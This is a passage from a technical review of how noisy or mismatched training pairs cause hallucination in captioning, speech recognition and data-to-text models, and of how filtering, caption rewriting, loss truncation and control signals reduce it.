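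The same caution applies to the best filters. The 6.9-point gain in DataComp came from combining CLIP similarity with a preference for images like those in ImageNet. When Fang and colleagues trained their filter further on ImageNet and two captioned image collections, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5.4 points but the average score rose by only 1.0. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a version of the filter rebuilt from public data, with gains of 4.5 and 1.5 points. This is fine for a model meant to recognise objects, but someone who wants a captioning model to stop inventing details cannot assume that the filter with the highest DataComp score removes the most mismatched pairs.

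### The right threshold depends on the training budget

A strict filter leaves fewer pairs, so a long training run has to repeat them more often. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a pool of 11.5 million pairs.

| Training data | Average score after 12.8 million examples | Average score after 102.4 million examples |
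|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| All pairs, with the top 30% weighted double | not tested | 19.6 |

Filtering helped in the short training run. In the long one, the model trained on filtered data did worse than the model trained on everything, having gone through each pair about 30 times rather than nine. The model trained on the mixture scored slightly higher than both. Its lead over the full-pool model is within the variation between runs on the average score but clearer on ImageNet, where its accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 9.0%.

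Gadre and colleagues found that the ranking of filters stayed largely the same across training budgets, but in their benchmark the pool grows with the budget. Even at the largest scale, the best filter left enough data that the model saw each pair only about nine times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticises earlier methods for setting thresholds without considering the budget, and gives formulas for predicting which parts of a pool are worth using for a given amount of training.

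Nicolicioiu and colleagues also showed that a model can filter its own training data. After each round of training, it scores the whole pool, and the highest-scoring 30% or 40% of pairs get double weight in the next round. A model trained from scratch on the final mixture scored 19.7, within the margin of error of the result with OpenAI's CLIP as the filter. This method needs no outside model, but a model that has learned from mismatched pairs might give them high scores.

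The setting that gives the highest average accuracy may not be the one that gives the fewest hallucinations. In the mixture, doubling the weight of the top 30% of pairs reduces the share of the remaining pairs only from 70% to 54% of the training data. If most of the mismatched pairs are among those remaining, a captioning model trained on the mixture would still learn from plenty of unsupported text. Some training methods keep such pairs but give the model a measure of how well each one matches.

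### What gets thrown away

Filters discard good pairs when the scoring model handles the input poorly. OpenAI's CLIP does badly on things that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle, so a filter based on it would tend to reject accurate captions about them. In the English–Polish comparison, one filter gave low scores to short sentences full of medical terms, the kind a medical translation system most needs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours speech that is easy to recognise. If a recogniser performs poorly on an accent, a dialect or a speech disorder, a filter based on it would reject correct transcripts of speech from the people who most need better recognition.

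Speech from national parliaments shows how uneven the losses from filtering can be. In *EuroSpeech*, Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) cut recordings from 22 countries into short segments, transcribed them with versions of Whisper and searched the official record for the best-matching passage. They scored each match by character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts characters, so one wrong word ending raises the score only slightly. They published the data in tiers so that users can choose how strictly to filter.

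| Parliament | Hours aligned | Hours with error below 20% | Hours with error below 10% | Share in the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 3,282 | 613 | 144 | 4% |
| Iceland | 1,586 | 647 | 171 | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 5,212 | 2,609 | 1,175 | 23% |
| Slovenia | 1,338 | 1,156 | 901 | 67% |
| Ukraine | 1,288 | 1,191 | 1,030 | 80% |

Malta began with more than twice as many hours as Ukraine and ended with about a seventh as many. Poor recognition of Maltese probably explains part of this, but recognition quality cannot explain all the differences in the table. On a separate test, Whisper had almost the same word error rate for Icelandic (20.0%) as for Slovenian (20.5%), yet 11% of the Icelandic hours and 67% of the Slovenian hours reached the strictest tier. The British parliament also lost most of its hours, although Whisper is very good at English. Another likely reason is that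 some parliaments edit their official records heavily, while others publish something close to the spoken words. A low match score can therefore result from a bad transcript or from poor recognition, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Training Whisper on at most a few hundred hours of the best-matching speech in each of six languages lowered its average word error rate from 29.2% to 15.1%. For Maltese, the rate fell from 72.2% to 25.9%. Pfisterer and colleagues did not also train on the looser tiers, so the results do not show whether the strict selection was necessary.

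Translation has the same problem. In *Just Go Parallel*, one filter kept 25 million of 33.9 million Chinese pairs (74%) but only 15.6 million of 54.1 million Indonesian pairs (29%). The Indonesian pairs may have been worse, or the scoring model may have been less reliable for Indonesian.

Developers can prevent the worst losses by checking the threshold against examples known to be good. Petrocheilos and colleagues also filtered by audio quality, using a model trained on ratings of synthetic English speech. Its conventional threshold of 3.0 would have removed 98.7% of their Greek recordings, including professional recordings of people reading aloud. After scoring recordings they knew were good, they lowered the threshold to 1.3, which removed 10.6%. This filter measures audio quality rather than match, but a match-score threshold taken from another language can fail in the same way.

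### Few studies count inventions

Average accuracy can change little even when hallucination changes a lot. If a speech recogniser's transcripts should each have 15 words, and it adds ten invented words to one in every hundred, its word error rate rises by only 0.7 points. That is the same as the difference between two of the filter combinations that Ngo and colleagues tried. They did not test their models on silence or music, so the fall from 37.2% to 20.7% does not show how often the filtered models write text when nobody is speaking. The DataComp results are even less direct evidence about hallucination, because CLIP models do not write text.

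Petrocheilos and colleagues credit their filters on speaking rate and alignment with ending the hallucinations of an early model that had scored over 100 on an internal hallucination benchmark. But they never tested the filters in isolation.

For images, *HalDec-Bench* (2025) measures how many captions contain unsupported content before and after filtering. When the large model Llama 4 judged each caption sentence, removing those it rejected substantially lowered the share of mismatched pairs for every source of captions. This drop is better evidence than benchmark accuracy because it shows that the filter removes the right pairs, but it does not measure how much less a captioning model invents after training on the filtered data. Models also had trouble detecting their own hallucinations, so a model should not judge captions it wrote.

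These scores are also not designed to find mismatched text that recurs across many pairs. Fang and colleagues deliberately considered only filters that judge each pair separately, because such filters are easy to run on billions of pairs. But boilerplate is harmful because it recurs, and a credit that gets through the filter 200 times receives the same score each time as a one-off mistake. Counting how many different inputs share the same line would find such text without a match score. *Granary* (2025), a speech dataset with machine-written transcripts, uses a similar method. It rejects transcripts that contain phrases from lists of what Whisper often makes up in each language.

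## Is it better to rewrite the text than to discard the pair?

A filter that rejects a bad caption or transcript also throws away the picture or recording, which may be usable. Another option is to keep the input and have a model write a new target, or pseudo-label. This saves data, but the model that writes the targets makes its own mistakes. In translation, Raunak and colleagues found that even a model trained without added noise produced more suspect pairs than its training data contained.

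### New captions for web images

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, combined rewriting with filtering. They started with 14 million images, most of them with captions from the web, and worked in five steps:

1. They trained a model on all the pairs, including the bad ones.
2. They made two copies and trained each one further on human-written captions from MSCOCO. One copy, the captioner, learned to write captions. The other, the filter, learned to judge whether a caption matches an image.
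3. The captioner wrote one new caption for every web image.
4. The filter checked the web caption and the new caption separately, and removed any that did not seem to match. An image could keep both captions, one or neither.
5. They trained a new model on the remaining pairs and the human-written captions.

One photograph had the web caption "from bridge near my house", and the captioner wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". Another picture's web caption gave the history of a castle, and the captioner wrote "a large building with a lot of windows on it". A model could infer the generated caption from the castle picture, but it would no longer learn what a castle looks like.

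The new model scored 105.1 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, compared with 102.2 for a model trained on the original pairs. Duplicating web captions until the original dataset was as large as the new one did not help. With 129 million images and a larger captioner and filter, the score rose from 105.4 to 109.6. All these models trained on MSCOCO captions again before the test, which may have hidden some of the damage from bad web captions. CIDEr also does not count invented details, so the gains are only indirect evidence that the models produced fewer of them.

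The filter rejected 25% of the new captions. When it shared most of its parameters with the captioner, it rejected only 8%, and the final model's score fell from 105.1 to 103.5. Li and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a filter that closely resembles the captioner tends to miss the captioner's mistakes.

Cleaner captions were not always better for training. When the captioner used beam search, the filter rejected only 19% of its captions, but the final model again scored 103.5. The better score came from training on sampled captions, which were more varied. Li and colleagues suggest that beam search produces safe, common captions from which a model learns little.

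BLIP needs some good captions to start with. Kang and colleagues, who were training a captioning model on web data alone, tried the method without MSCOCO. They suggest that it works best when clean captions of the right kind are available to train the captioner and filter.

### Rewriting compared with filtering

*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) tested whether new captions could make images that a filter would discard useful for training. The study used a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs and generated the captions with BLIP2, a successor to BLIP. The table shows how often CLIP models trained on each dataset ranked the right caption first for an image, or the right image first for a caption.

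| Training data | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| All images with web captions | 13.2% |
| Only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity | 19.7% |
| Those pairs, plus new captions for the other images if similarity was high enough | 38.0% |
| Those pairs, plus new captions for all the other images | 40.5% |
| All images with new captions | 41.7% |

On this test, rewriting was far better than discarding, and not only because it kept more images. When Nguyen and colleagues kept just the 30% of images that passed the filter and changed only their captions, the score still rose by more than half. However, the test may favor BLIP2's captions. Like BLIP2's captions, the human-written test captions describe what is visible, and BLIP2 was trained on MSCOCO, which supplied some of the test captions.

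The best dataset for recognising objects combined web and new captions and removed the poor matches from both. It beat the strongest filter in DataComp by 2% on ImageNet and by 4% on average over the 38 tasks. The advantage on ImageNet shrank as the pool grew, from 2.5% with 400 million pairs to 1.2% with 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it shrank partly because the new captions are too alike. Each one contained more words for visible things than a typical web caption, but together they had fewer distinct three-word sequences than the web captions did.

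Choosing the captioner with the best benchmark score can make this worse. Further training on MSCOCO raised BLIP2's CIDEr score from 80.6 to 119.7, but reduced the number of distinct three-word sequences in a million captions from 2.7 million to 2.0 million. Training a CLIP model on the new captions instead of the old ones lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 28.1% to 22.7%, although it got better at matching captions to images.

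### Captions for image generators

In an image generator, the caption is the input and the picture is the target. If a caption mentions a hat that isn't in the picture, training teaches the generator that it can ignore the word "hat". If the caption leaves out a visible hat, the generator learns to add things nobody requested.

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI rewrote the training captions for DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. OpenAI first trained a captioner on pairs of images and text, but it tended to leave out details, as the people who wrote the text had. The team then trained it further on a small set of long descriptions covering the background, colours, style and any writing in the image, and used it to caption every image in the dataset.

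The original text for a picture of an iron on a quilt was "is he finished...just about!", so almost any description was an improvement. But the new captions were not always reliable. For a picture of a jar, a version of the captioner trained to write short captions described the contents as rhubarb liqueur, while the version trained to write long ones described pieces of rhubarb "waiting to be pickled".

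To measure the effect, Betker and colleagues trained generators that differed only in their captions. Generators trained on 95% new captions produced images with slightly higher CLIP similarity to the original captions and much higher similarity to long descriptions. More new captions worked better across the range tested, from 65% to 95%, and DALL-E 3 used 95%. The team kept 5% original captions so that the generator would not depend on the captioner's quirks, such as starting every caption with "a".

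Betker and colleagues concluded that the new captions had no downside, but they describe two later in the same paper. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were, and DALL-E 3 is unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also invented species names for drawings of plants, even when the correct name was printed in the picture, and DALL-E 3 has trouble drawing particular species. They attribute both of DALL-E 3's faults to the captions. They did not test this by correcting the captions, but the explanation is plausible because the generator's errors closely match the captioner's.

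### What captioning models get wrong

By 2024, many developers of image generators were using captions written by models. Yu, Yang and colleagues compared such captions with the web text they replaced in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024). They used two models, LLaVA-7B-v1.6 and Share-Captioner, to caption 400,000 images from Conceptual Captions and another web collection. The language model GPT-4o listed the objects in each caption for a sample of 1,000 images and judged whether they were in the picture. The researchers then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on each set of captions and tested it on 800 prompts.

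| | Web text | LLaVA | Share-Captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 10 | 118 | 154 |
| Objects per caption | 2.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Share of objects not in the image | 18.8% | 17.0% | 19.7% |
| Prompts the generator followed | 36.5% | 38.8% | 41.5% |

The share of wrong objects was about the same for all three, but the new captions mentioned three times as many objects as the web text. Rewriting therefore added correct details, but it also raised the number of wrong objects per caption from 0.4 to roughly 1.1–1.3.

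This comparison probably makes the web text look better than it usually is. Google had already removed names and places from Conceptual Captions, along with captions that did not match the image at all. GPT-4o also had instructions to list only visible things, so an unsupported date or price would not have counted as an error.

The errors in the new captions mostly concerned colour, position, number and features such as whether a door is open. LLaVA made more errors with colours and features, and Share-Captioner with colours and positions. Some mistakes came from the language prior. For example, LLaVA described a box of gelatine that contained four envelopes and added that these were "likely for mailing purposes".

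Mistakes like this are harder to notice than an advertisement in the alt text, because the rest of the caption fits the picture. They may also be more consistent, since thousands of website authors make different mistakes, while a captioner that confuses left and right will do so throughout the dataset. The experiments on repeated and varied noise suggest that this consistency makes each error more harmful, although Yu and colleagues did not test that.

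Image generators trained on the new captions did better than those trained on the web text, despite the captions' errors. Share-Captioner's captions had the highest proportion of wrong objects but gave the best result, so the amount of useful detail may have mattered more than the error rate. The researchers did not train a generator on corrected versions of the same captions, so the results do not show how much harm the errors did.

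They did try to reduce the influence of suspect words. Their method measures the probability the captioner assigns to each word without the image, and gives words that are easy to guess less weight in the generator's training. With this change, the share of prompts the generator followed rose from 41.5% to 43.0% for Share-Captioner's captions and from 38.8% to 40.3% for LLaVA's. Differences this small could be due to chance. For LLaVA's captions, success on prompts about the number of objects fell from 21% to 12%. The study is marked as work in progress and still has placeholders in its text, so all its results are preliminary.

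More recent work checks the new captions against the image. In *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o list the objects in a caption and suggest others that often appear with them. Three object detectors then search the image for all of them. GPT-4o rewrites the caption, removing objects that none of the detectors found and adding any new ones they did find. The association between objects therefore determines only what the detectors look for. But the detectors do not check colours or actions, and GPT-4o rewrites the caption without seeing the image, so it could introduce new errors.

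### Replacing transcripts with Whisper's

In speech recognition, developers often train a small "student" model on transcripts produced by a larger "teacher" model. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) did this in *Distil-Whisper*, using Whisper large-v2 as the teacher and 21,170 hours of English speech from nine public collections. The recordings already had transcripts, but their punctuation and formatting differed, so the team replaced the transcripts with Whisper's.

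They checked the new transcripts against the original ones and dropped any recording where the word error rate between the two was above 10%, which removed 45.4% of the data. In shorter training runs, the student's average error rate was 13.4% without the filter and 11.4% with it. Most of the improvement came from removing a small number of very bad transcripts. A limit of 80% removed only 6.2% of the data and lowered the error rate to 12.1%.

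The student copied the whole of Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the audio, and kept it unchanged. It also started with the first and last of the 32 layers that write the text. Training then minimised:

loss = 0.8 · (divergence of the student's next-word probabilities from the teacher's) + 1.0 · (log loss on the teacher's transcript)

The first term teaches the student how likely the teacher found every possible next word, including those it did not write.

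The table compares the two models on long recordings that neither the student's training data nor its filter had included.

| | Whisper large-v2 | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Substituted words | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Missing words | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Word error rate | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 23,792 | 18,503 |

The student added fewer words and repeated fewer, but transcribed more spoken words incorrectly. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it hallucinates less than its teacher. But both models transcribed the recordings in separate chunks, without the retries Whisper normally uses when its output looks unreliable. With its usual method, Whisper's word error rate was 10.4%, lower than the student's. The researchers also did not compare the number of added words for students trained with and without the filter, so they cannot attribute the improvement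 to the filter.

Their filter needs existing transcripts, while *uDistil-Whisper* works without them. *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper* (2024) uses a simpler rule and drops any transcript that contains an implausibly long word, with a limit of 16 characters for English and 30 for German. This rule could catch a long string of repeated syllables, but not a subtitle credit made of ordinary words.

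*Granary*, NVIDIA's dataset for 25 European languages, uses Whisper large-v3 on a much larger scale. Whisper often invents text over noise, so the developers combined it with a voice activity detector and removed suspected hallucinations. They kept 643,000 of 1.06 million hours, or between 48% and 75% of each of the three source collections. These figures reflect all the filters, not only those for hallucinations.

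Zolkepli quotes an average word error rate across the 25 languages of 8.1% for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, which was trained on Granary, and 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) cites another student that outperformed its Whisper teacher on average across Arabic dialects. A student can therefore become more accurate than its teacher, but none of these comparisons measures what the student writes when the audio is silent.

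### Transcripts that nobody could have spoken

In *TADA*, Dang, Rao and colleagues (2026) look for invented text by checking its timing. Their model turns text into speech, so the transcript is the input and the recording is the target. They transcribed about 900,000 hours of recordings, using Whisper for Chinese and Japanese and NVIDIA's Parakeet for the rest.

Forced alignment then assigned each token of a transcript, in order, to one position in the audio, with 50 positions per second. The team dropped a recording if tokens filled more than three positions in a row, since nobody can say four tokens in less than a tenth of a second. Such crowding can be a sign of invented words, which the aligner must still place somewhere in the audio. The team also dropped recordings with a gap of more than three seconds between tokens, which suggests missing text or a stretch without speech.

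These rules don't need a second transcript, but a short invented phrase such as "Thank you" may have too few tokens to exceed the limit. The rule about gaps also removes correct transcripts of speakers who pause for a long time.

In a voice imitation test, none of the outputs from Dang and colleagues' model had a character error rate above 15%, their threshold for a hallucination. Three other systems had 17, 24 and 41 such outputs. Dang and colleagues credit their model's design, which produces exactly one unit of speech per token and so makes it hard to skip or add words. They did not train a version without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

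### Does the student keep the teacher's habit?

Zolkepli objects that filtering Whisper's transcripts removes silent clips along with the invented text, so the student never learns to output nothing for silence and keeps inventing text as its teacher does. As evidence, Zolkepli notes that speech collections contain very few such clips to begin with. A search for loops and for text over audio without speech found them in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube recordings. In GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the parts with speech, the figure was 0.41%. AudioSet also has much more background noise, so the cutting may not explain the whole difference. But Distil-Whisper was trained partly on GigaSpeech, which supports the claim that the student's training data contained little silence.

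This does not prove that the student still invents text for silence. If the training data has no silent clips, the student's output on silence depends on its initial parameters. When a student starts with parts copied from Whisper, as Distil-Whisper does, nothing in the training directly changes how those parts handle silence. A student that starts from random parameters could still invent text, but it would be unlikely to write a subtitle credit that the filter had removed from all its training data.

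The strongest evidence against Zolkepli is that Distil-Whisper inserts and repeats fewer words than its teacher on long recordings of speech. Its small decoder, the part that writes the text, does not seem to be the reason. Whisper large-v3-turbo has four decoder layers instead of 32, yet in Zolkepli's tests it produced words for 59.5% of silent clips, barely less than large-v3, and was much more prone to repetition loops. But turbo is a different model with different training, so it may not be a good guide to Distil-Whisper. Results on long speech recordings are also a poor substitute for a test on silence, which neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Zolkepli reports for Distil-Whisper.

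Canary cannot settle the dispute either, because NVIDIA also trained it on recordings without speech. When a detector finds no speech in a clip, the developer already knows the correct transcript is empty, and so does not have to discard the clip or use a model to write a better transcript.

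## Can the training objective make a model rely on its input?

Instead of filtering or rewriting the training pairs, developers can change what the model learns from them, either by altering the loss or by giving the model a signal of how reliable each pair is. This keeps every image and table in the data and doesn't require a second model to write new targets.

A model can produce less unsupported content without relying more on its input. For example, a captioning model that wrote "a photo" under every picture would never produce unsupported content. Evaluations of these methods therefore need to measure both unsupported content and how much correct content remains, but some studies report only the first.

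### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto, who showed that log loss pushes a model to reproduce its bad targets, proposed a simple change called loss truncation. The model ignores a share *c* of the training examples, those with the highest loss:

truncated loss = −log p(*y* | *x*) if this is below the cut-off, otherwise 0

Training starts with a warm-up on all the data, using ordinary log loss. The program then tracks the losses on the last 10,000 examples and sets the cut-off so that a share *c* of them lie above it. The warm-up is necessary because an untrained model assigns low probability to every target, so its losses do little to distinguish bad targets from good ones. The warm-up also lets the model learn grammar and vocabulary from pairs that the cut-off later excludes.

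High loss is a sign of a mismatch because the model has to guess whatever the input does not contain. The model can give "flood" a high probability in the headline of an article about a flood, but if the headline says "Thursday" and the article gives no date, it has to divide its probability among seven days and the option of naming no day. In Kang and Hashimoto's sample of 300 headlines, more than 80% of those with a loss above 40 contained unsupported facts.

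But correct text can be improbable too. A rare surname, a technical term or a joke in a headline raises the loss, even if the article fully supports it. Long targets also tend to have a higher total loss. For the headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6, although only 35% of the sample contained unsupported facts. At that setting, the method would discard at least 38% of the supported headlines even if its ranking were perfect.

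They also prove a limit on how far the model's output can be from human text, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1:

distance² ≤ ½ · (divergence of the model from the remaining data) + 2*c* + *c*²

With *c* at 0.6, the last two terms add up to 1.56, which is more than the distance can ever be. The limit is informative only when *c* is below about 0.41, so it does not support the paper's setting.

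In the main test of accuracy, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the model trained with loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the journalists' own and 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search. However, the truncated model's headlines also went through a selection step, in which the program sampled many headlines per article and picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss. The workers did not rate the truncated model without this step, or the ordinary model with it, so we can't tell how much truncation contributed.

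The selection also made the headlines much more alike. The ordinary model scored 0.98 for diversity, while the truncated model scored 0.88 without the selection and 0.12 with it. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that their approach favours titles that are easy to predict.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the method on five collections of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or (in the medical collections) condition that was not in the source.

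| Collection | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Loss truncation, which drops high-loss examples during training, helped on every dataset, but only slightly on XSum. Targets with and without unsupported details had losses that overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. On CNN/DailyMail, after one pass through the data, the average loss was 0.134 for targets with unsupported details and 0.112 for the rest. Most words in a target are not names or numbers, so a high loss on an unsupported name or number has little effect on the target's average.

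Flores and Cohan therefore tried ranking the examples by their loss on only names, numbers and similar details, as in the last column. This halved the rate on Cochrane and ASSET but did worse than ordinary truncation on the other three datasets. The method relies on unsupported details having a higher loss, but on XSum, unsupported names had a lower average loss (0.946) than supported ones (1.354). This may be because all the models started from a version of BART, a pretrained text generator, that had already been trained on XSum's noisy pairs.

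The improvement on Cochrane is also less impressive than it looks. ROUGE overlap with the experts' summaries fell from 44.7 with ordinary training to 37.6 with truncation and 21.8 with the names-only version. A separate measure of faithfulness, based on answering questions about the text, also fell. A summary with no names or numbers can't count as hallucinated under this definition, so the model may mostly have learned to leave them out.

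Truncation probably also misses boilerplate. Some Cochrane targets contain the line "The evidence is current to" and a date that is not in the input, and models trained on them wrote the line with wrong dates. Once a model has learned such a line, only the date adds much to the loss. The subtitle credit in the silent-clip example had a probability of 1.4%, or a loss of about 4.3, and a correct 20-word transcript would have nearly the same loss if each word added 0.2.

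On CNN/DailyMail, a cruder method beat both kinds of truncation. Flores and Cohan deleted every target sentence that contained an unsupported name or number, then trained as usual. The hallucination rate fell to 32.0%, and ROUGE rose from 29.9 to 34.5.

### Telling the model how well each pair matches

A developer can also label a suspect pair instead of ignoring it. In their captioning study, Kang and colleagues calculate the CLIP similarity of every image and caption, and divide the pairs into eight levels. The level *z* becomes an extra input to the model:

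loss = −log p(*c* | *I*, *z*)

During training, *z* is set to the pair's own level, so the model learns to write unrelated captions at low levels and well-matched ones at high levels. In effect, it learns a separate mismatch rate for each level. When someone uses the model, *z* is always set high, where that rate is low.

To test this, Kang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the captions in Conceptual Captions with captions from other images chosen at random. As the share rose, the plain model's output became much worse. Filtering by CLIP similarity reduced the decline, and the labelled model declined least. However, CLIP can easily detect mismatches created by random replacement.

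They also trained on the original data and tested the models on MSCOCO without any training on its captions. One model used the similarity *s* as a weight, which reduces the influence of poor pairs without removing them:

loss = −average of *s* · log p(*c* | *I*)

The table gives each model's CIDEr score and how often a search with the generated caption returned the right image first.

| Method | CIDEr | Right image first |
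|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.56 | 25.4% |
| Loss weighted by CLIP similarity | 50.86 | 28.8% |
| Only pairs with similarity above 0.3 | 54.66 | 31.6% |
| Labels, with level 7 at use | 62.04 | 40.0% |

The search results are good evidence that the labelled model was not just avoiding errors by writing vague captions, since a vague caption fits many images. For a picture of cattle, it wrote "Cows grazing in a field" at level 5 and added a storm cloud at level 7. But the search used the same CLIP model that had assigned the levels, so the captions may partly reflect wording that CLIP scores highly. That could explain why the model's captions did better in the search than captions written by people, which found the right image 34.6% of the time.

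Kang and colleagues then trained the models for longer, so that they memorised much of the data, and counted how many training captions each model reproduced exactly.

| Model | Mismatched captions (similarity below 0.15) | Well-matched captions (above 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,350 | 8,092 |
| Labels, level 3 | 10,527 | 225 |
| Labels, level 7 | 47 | 10,562 |

The labelled model had memorised even more of the mismatched captions than the plain one, but it hardly ever wrote them at level 7. With labels, a model therefore still learns the noise but keeps it separate from the text users ask for.

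The separation depends on how accurate the labels are, and a caption that fits its image except for an unsupported detail can still get a high level. At level 7, the model described a restaurant in a photograph as a nod to the late 19th century. Kang and colleagues did not count such claims.

At level 8, the highest, CIDEr fell to 53.50, below the result for filtering, probably because few training pairs scored that high. A developer has to find the right level by testing. The advantage over filtering shrank from 7.4 points to 3.0 after both models had trained on human-written captions from MSCOCO.

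### Control signals for text about tables

The same idea had already worked for tables. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, gave each WikiBio table one of five tags according to how noisy its target was, and always used the cleanest tag when generating new text. The simpler of two noise scores counts words:

noise = 1 − (number of different target words found in the table / number of different words in the target)

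This treats "footballer" as noise when the table lists only the clubs someone played for. The other score compares a model that sees the table with one that has learned only from the target texts:

noise = share of target words that the model with the table predicts wrongly and finds less likely than the model without it

Suppose the table gives a profession but no nationality, and the target says "is a French writer". After "is a", the model with the table assigns most of its probability to the profession. The model without the table assigns some probability to every nationality, so it gives "French" a higher probability than the model with the table does, and the word counts as noise. If a table lists a person's football clubs but not their profession, "footballer" doesn't count as noise, because the model with the table can infer it from the clubs.

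People then rated the sentences for 200 tables.

| Training | Faithful sentences | Table cells expressed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 4.5 |
| Tags based on word counts | 76% | 4.3 |
| Tags based on two models | 66% | 4.5 |

With the second kind of tag, the sentences became more faithful and still expressed as many cells, so the model did not improve by saying less, although PARENT recall dropped slightly, from 42.0 to 40.3. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data was worse because it reduced recall to 37.7 and barely changed precision.

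A single tag for a whole sentence is imprecise when only a date and a nationality are unsupported. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, label each word instead. Their model has three parallel decoders and adds up their internal states:

state = *a* · content + *b* · hallucination + *c* · fluency

During training, the content decoder has a weight of 0.5 for a supported word and 0 for an unsupported one. The hallucination decoder's weights are the reverse, so it learns the unsupported words and the content decoder does not. The third decoder's weight is always 0.5. When the model generates text, the content decoder's weight is 0.4 and the hallucination decoder's is 0.1. Setting the hallucination weight to zero made the text slightly more precise, but it covered less of the table.

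On WikiBio, the share of unsupported words fell from 4.20% with a standard model to 1.43%, while the average sentence grew from 13.8 to 14.6 words. This result is weakened by the use of the same software to label the training data and judge the output. Rebuffel and colleagues compared the software's labels with human labels and found that it had caught only about 60% of the unsupported words.

They also trained a standard model on targets with the unsupported words deleted. Human judges found 86.1% of its sentences factual, compared with 76.6% for the three-decoder model, but its sentences expressed fewer table cells on average (4.07 versus 4.46). For the historian Wayne Dynes, it wrote that Dynes "is a professor" and left out his date of birth and two other occupations. The three-decoder model included the date and more of the occupations, but it also called Dynes American, which is not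 in the table.

A harder test used ToTTo's original sentences, before annotators had removed the unsupported phrases. Judges rated 55.9% of the three-decoder model's outputs fully factual, compared with 20.6% for the standard model and 50.0% for the one trained on shortened targets. The three-decoder model also covered the most table cells. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 tables, in which case the gap between 55.9% and 50.0% would be two tables, too few to show a real difference.

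### Matching losses and the CHAIR score

For images, the usual measure of invented content is CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It compares the objects that a caption mentions with those that people have described or outlined in the image. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

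On MSCOCO, software first sorts the words into 80 categories, so that "puppy" and "chihuahua" both count as "dog". CHAIR misses anything outside these categories, along with wrong colours, numbers and actions.

CHAIRs also depends heavily on length. If each object has a 5% chance of being invented, 14% of captions with three objects contain an invention, compared with 40% of captions with ten. In an extreme case reported in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026), a training method that lets a model stop earlier cut CHAIRs for PaliGemma-3b from 51.0% to 15.8%. But the model's answers were less than half as long, and recall, the share of real objects they mentioned, fell from 76.3% to 56.1%. CHAIRi also fell, from 15.3% to 6.5%, probably because inventions tend to come late in a long answer. A low CHAIR score is therefore convincing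 only if length and recall have not fallen too.

Many captioning models have extra training objectives that depend directly on whether text and image belong together. A contrastive loss compares an image's own caption with the other captions in the same batch of training data:

loss = −log [exp(sim(*I*, *c*) / *τ*) / sum over all captions *c′* in the batch of exp(sim(*I*, *c′*) / *τ*)]

Here sim measures similarity, and *τ* controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in it. A matching loss is simpler and trains the model to predict whether a caption belongs to an image.

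*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained models with different combinations of these objectives. Neither did much to reduce invented objects, even though both seem to supply what log loss lacks. The ordinary loss on the caption's words had the most influence.

A likely reason is that a model can pick the right caption from a batch without checking every detail. "A dog on a sofa with a ball" fits a picture of a dog on a sofa better than a caption about mountains does, even if the picture has no ball. Both objectives also treat every pair in the data as a true match, so mismatched pairs reward the model for matching images with the wrong captions. A loss aimed at individual objects worked better. It hides the object words in a caption and trains the model to restore them using the image, which reduced object hallucination by up to 17.4%.

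### Rewarding whole outputs

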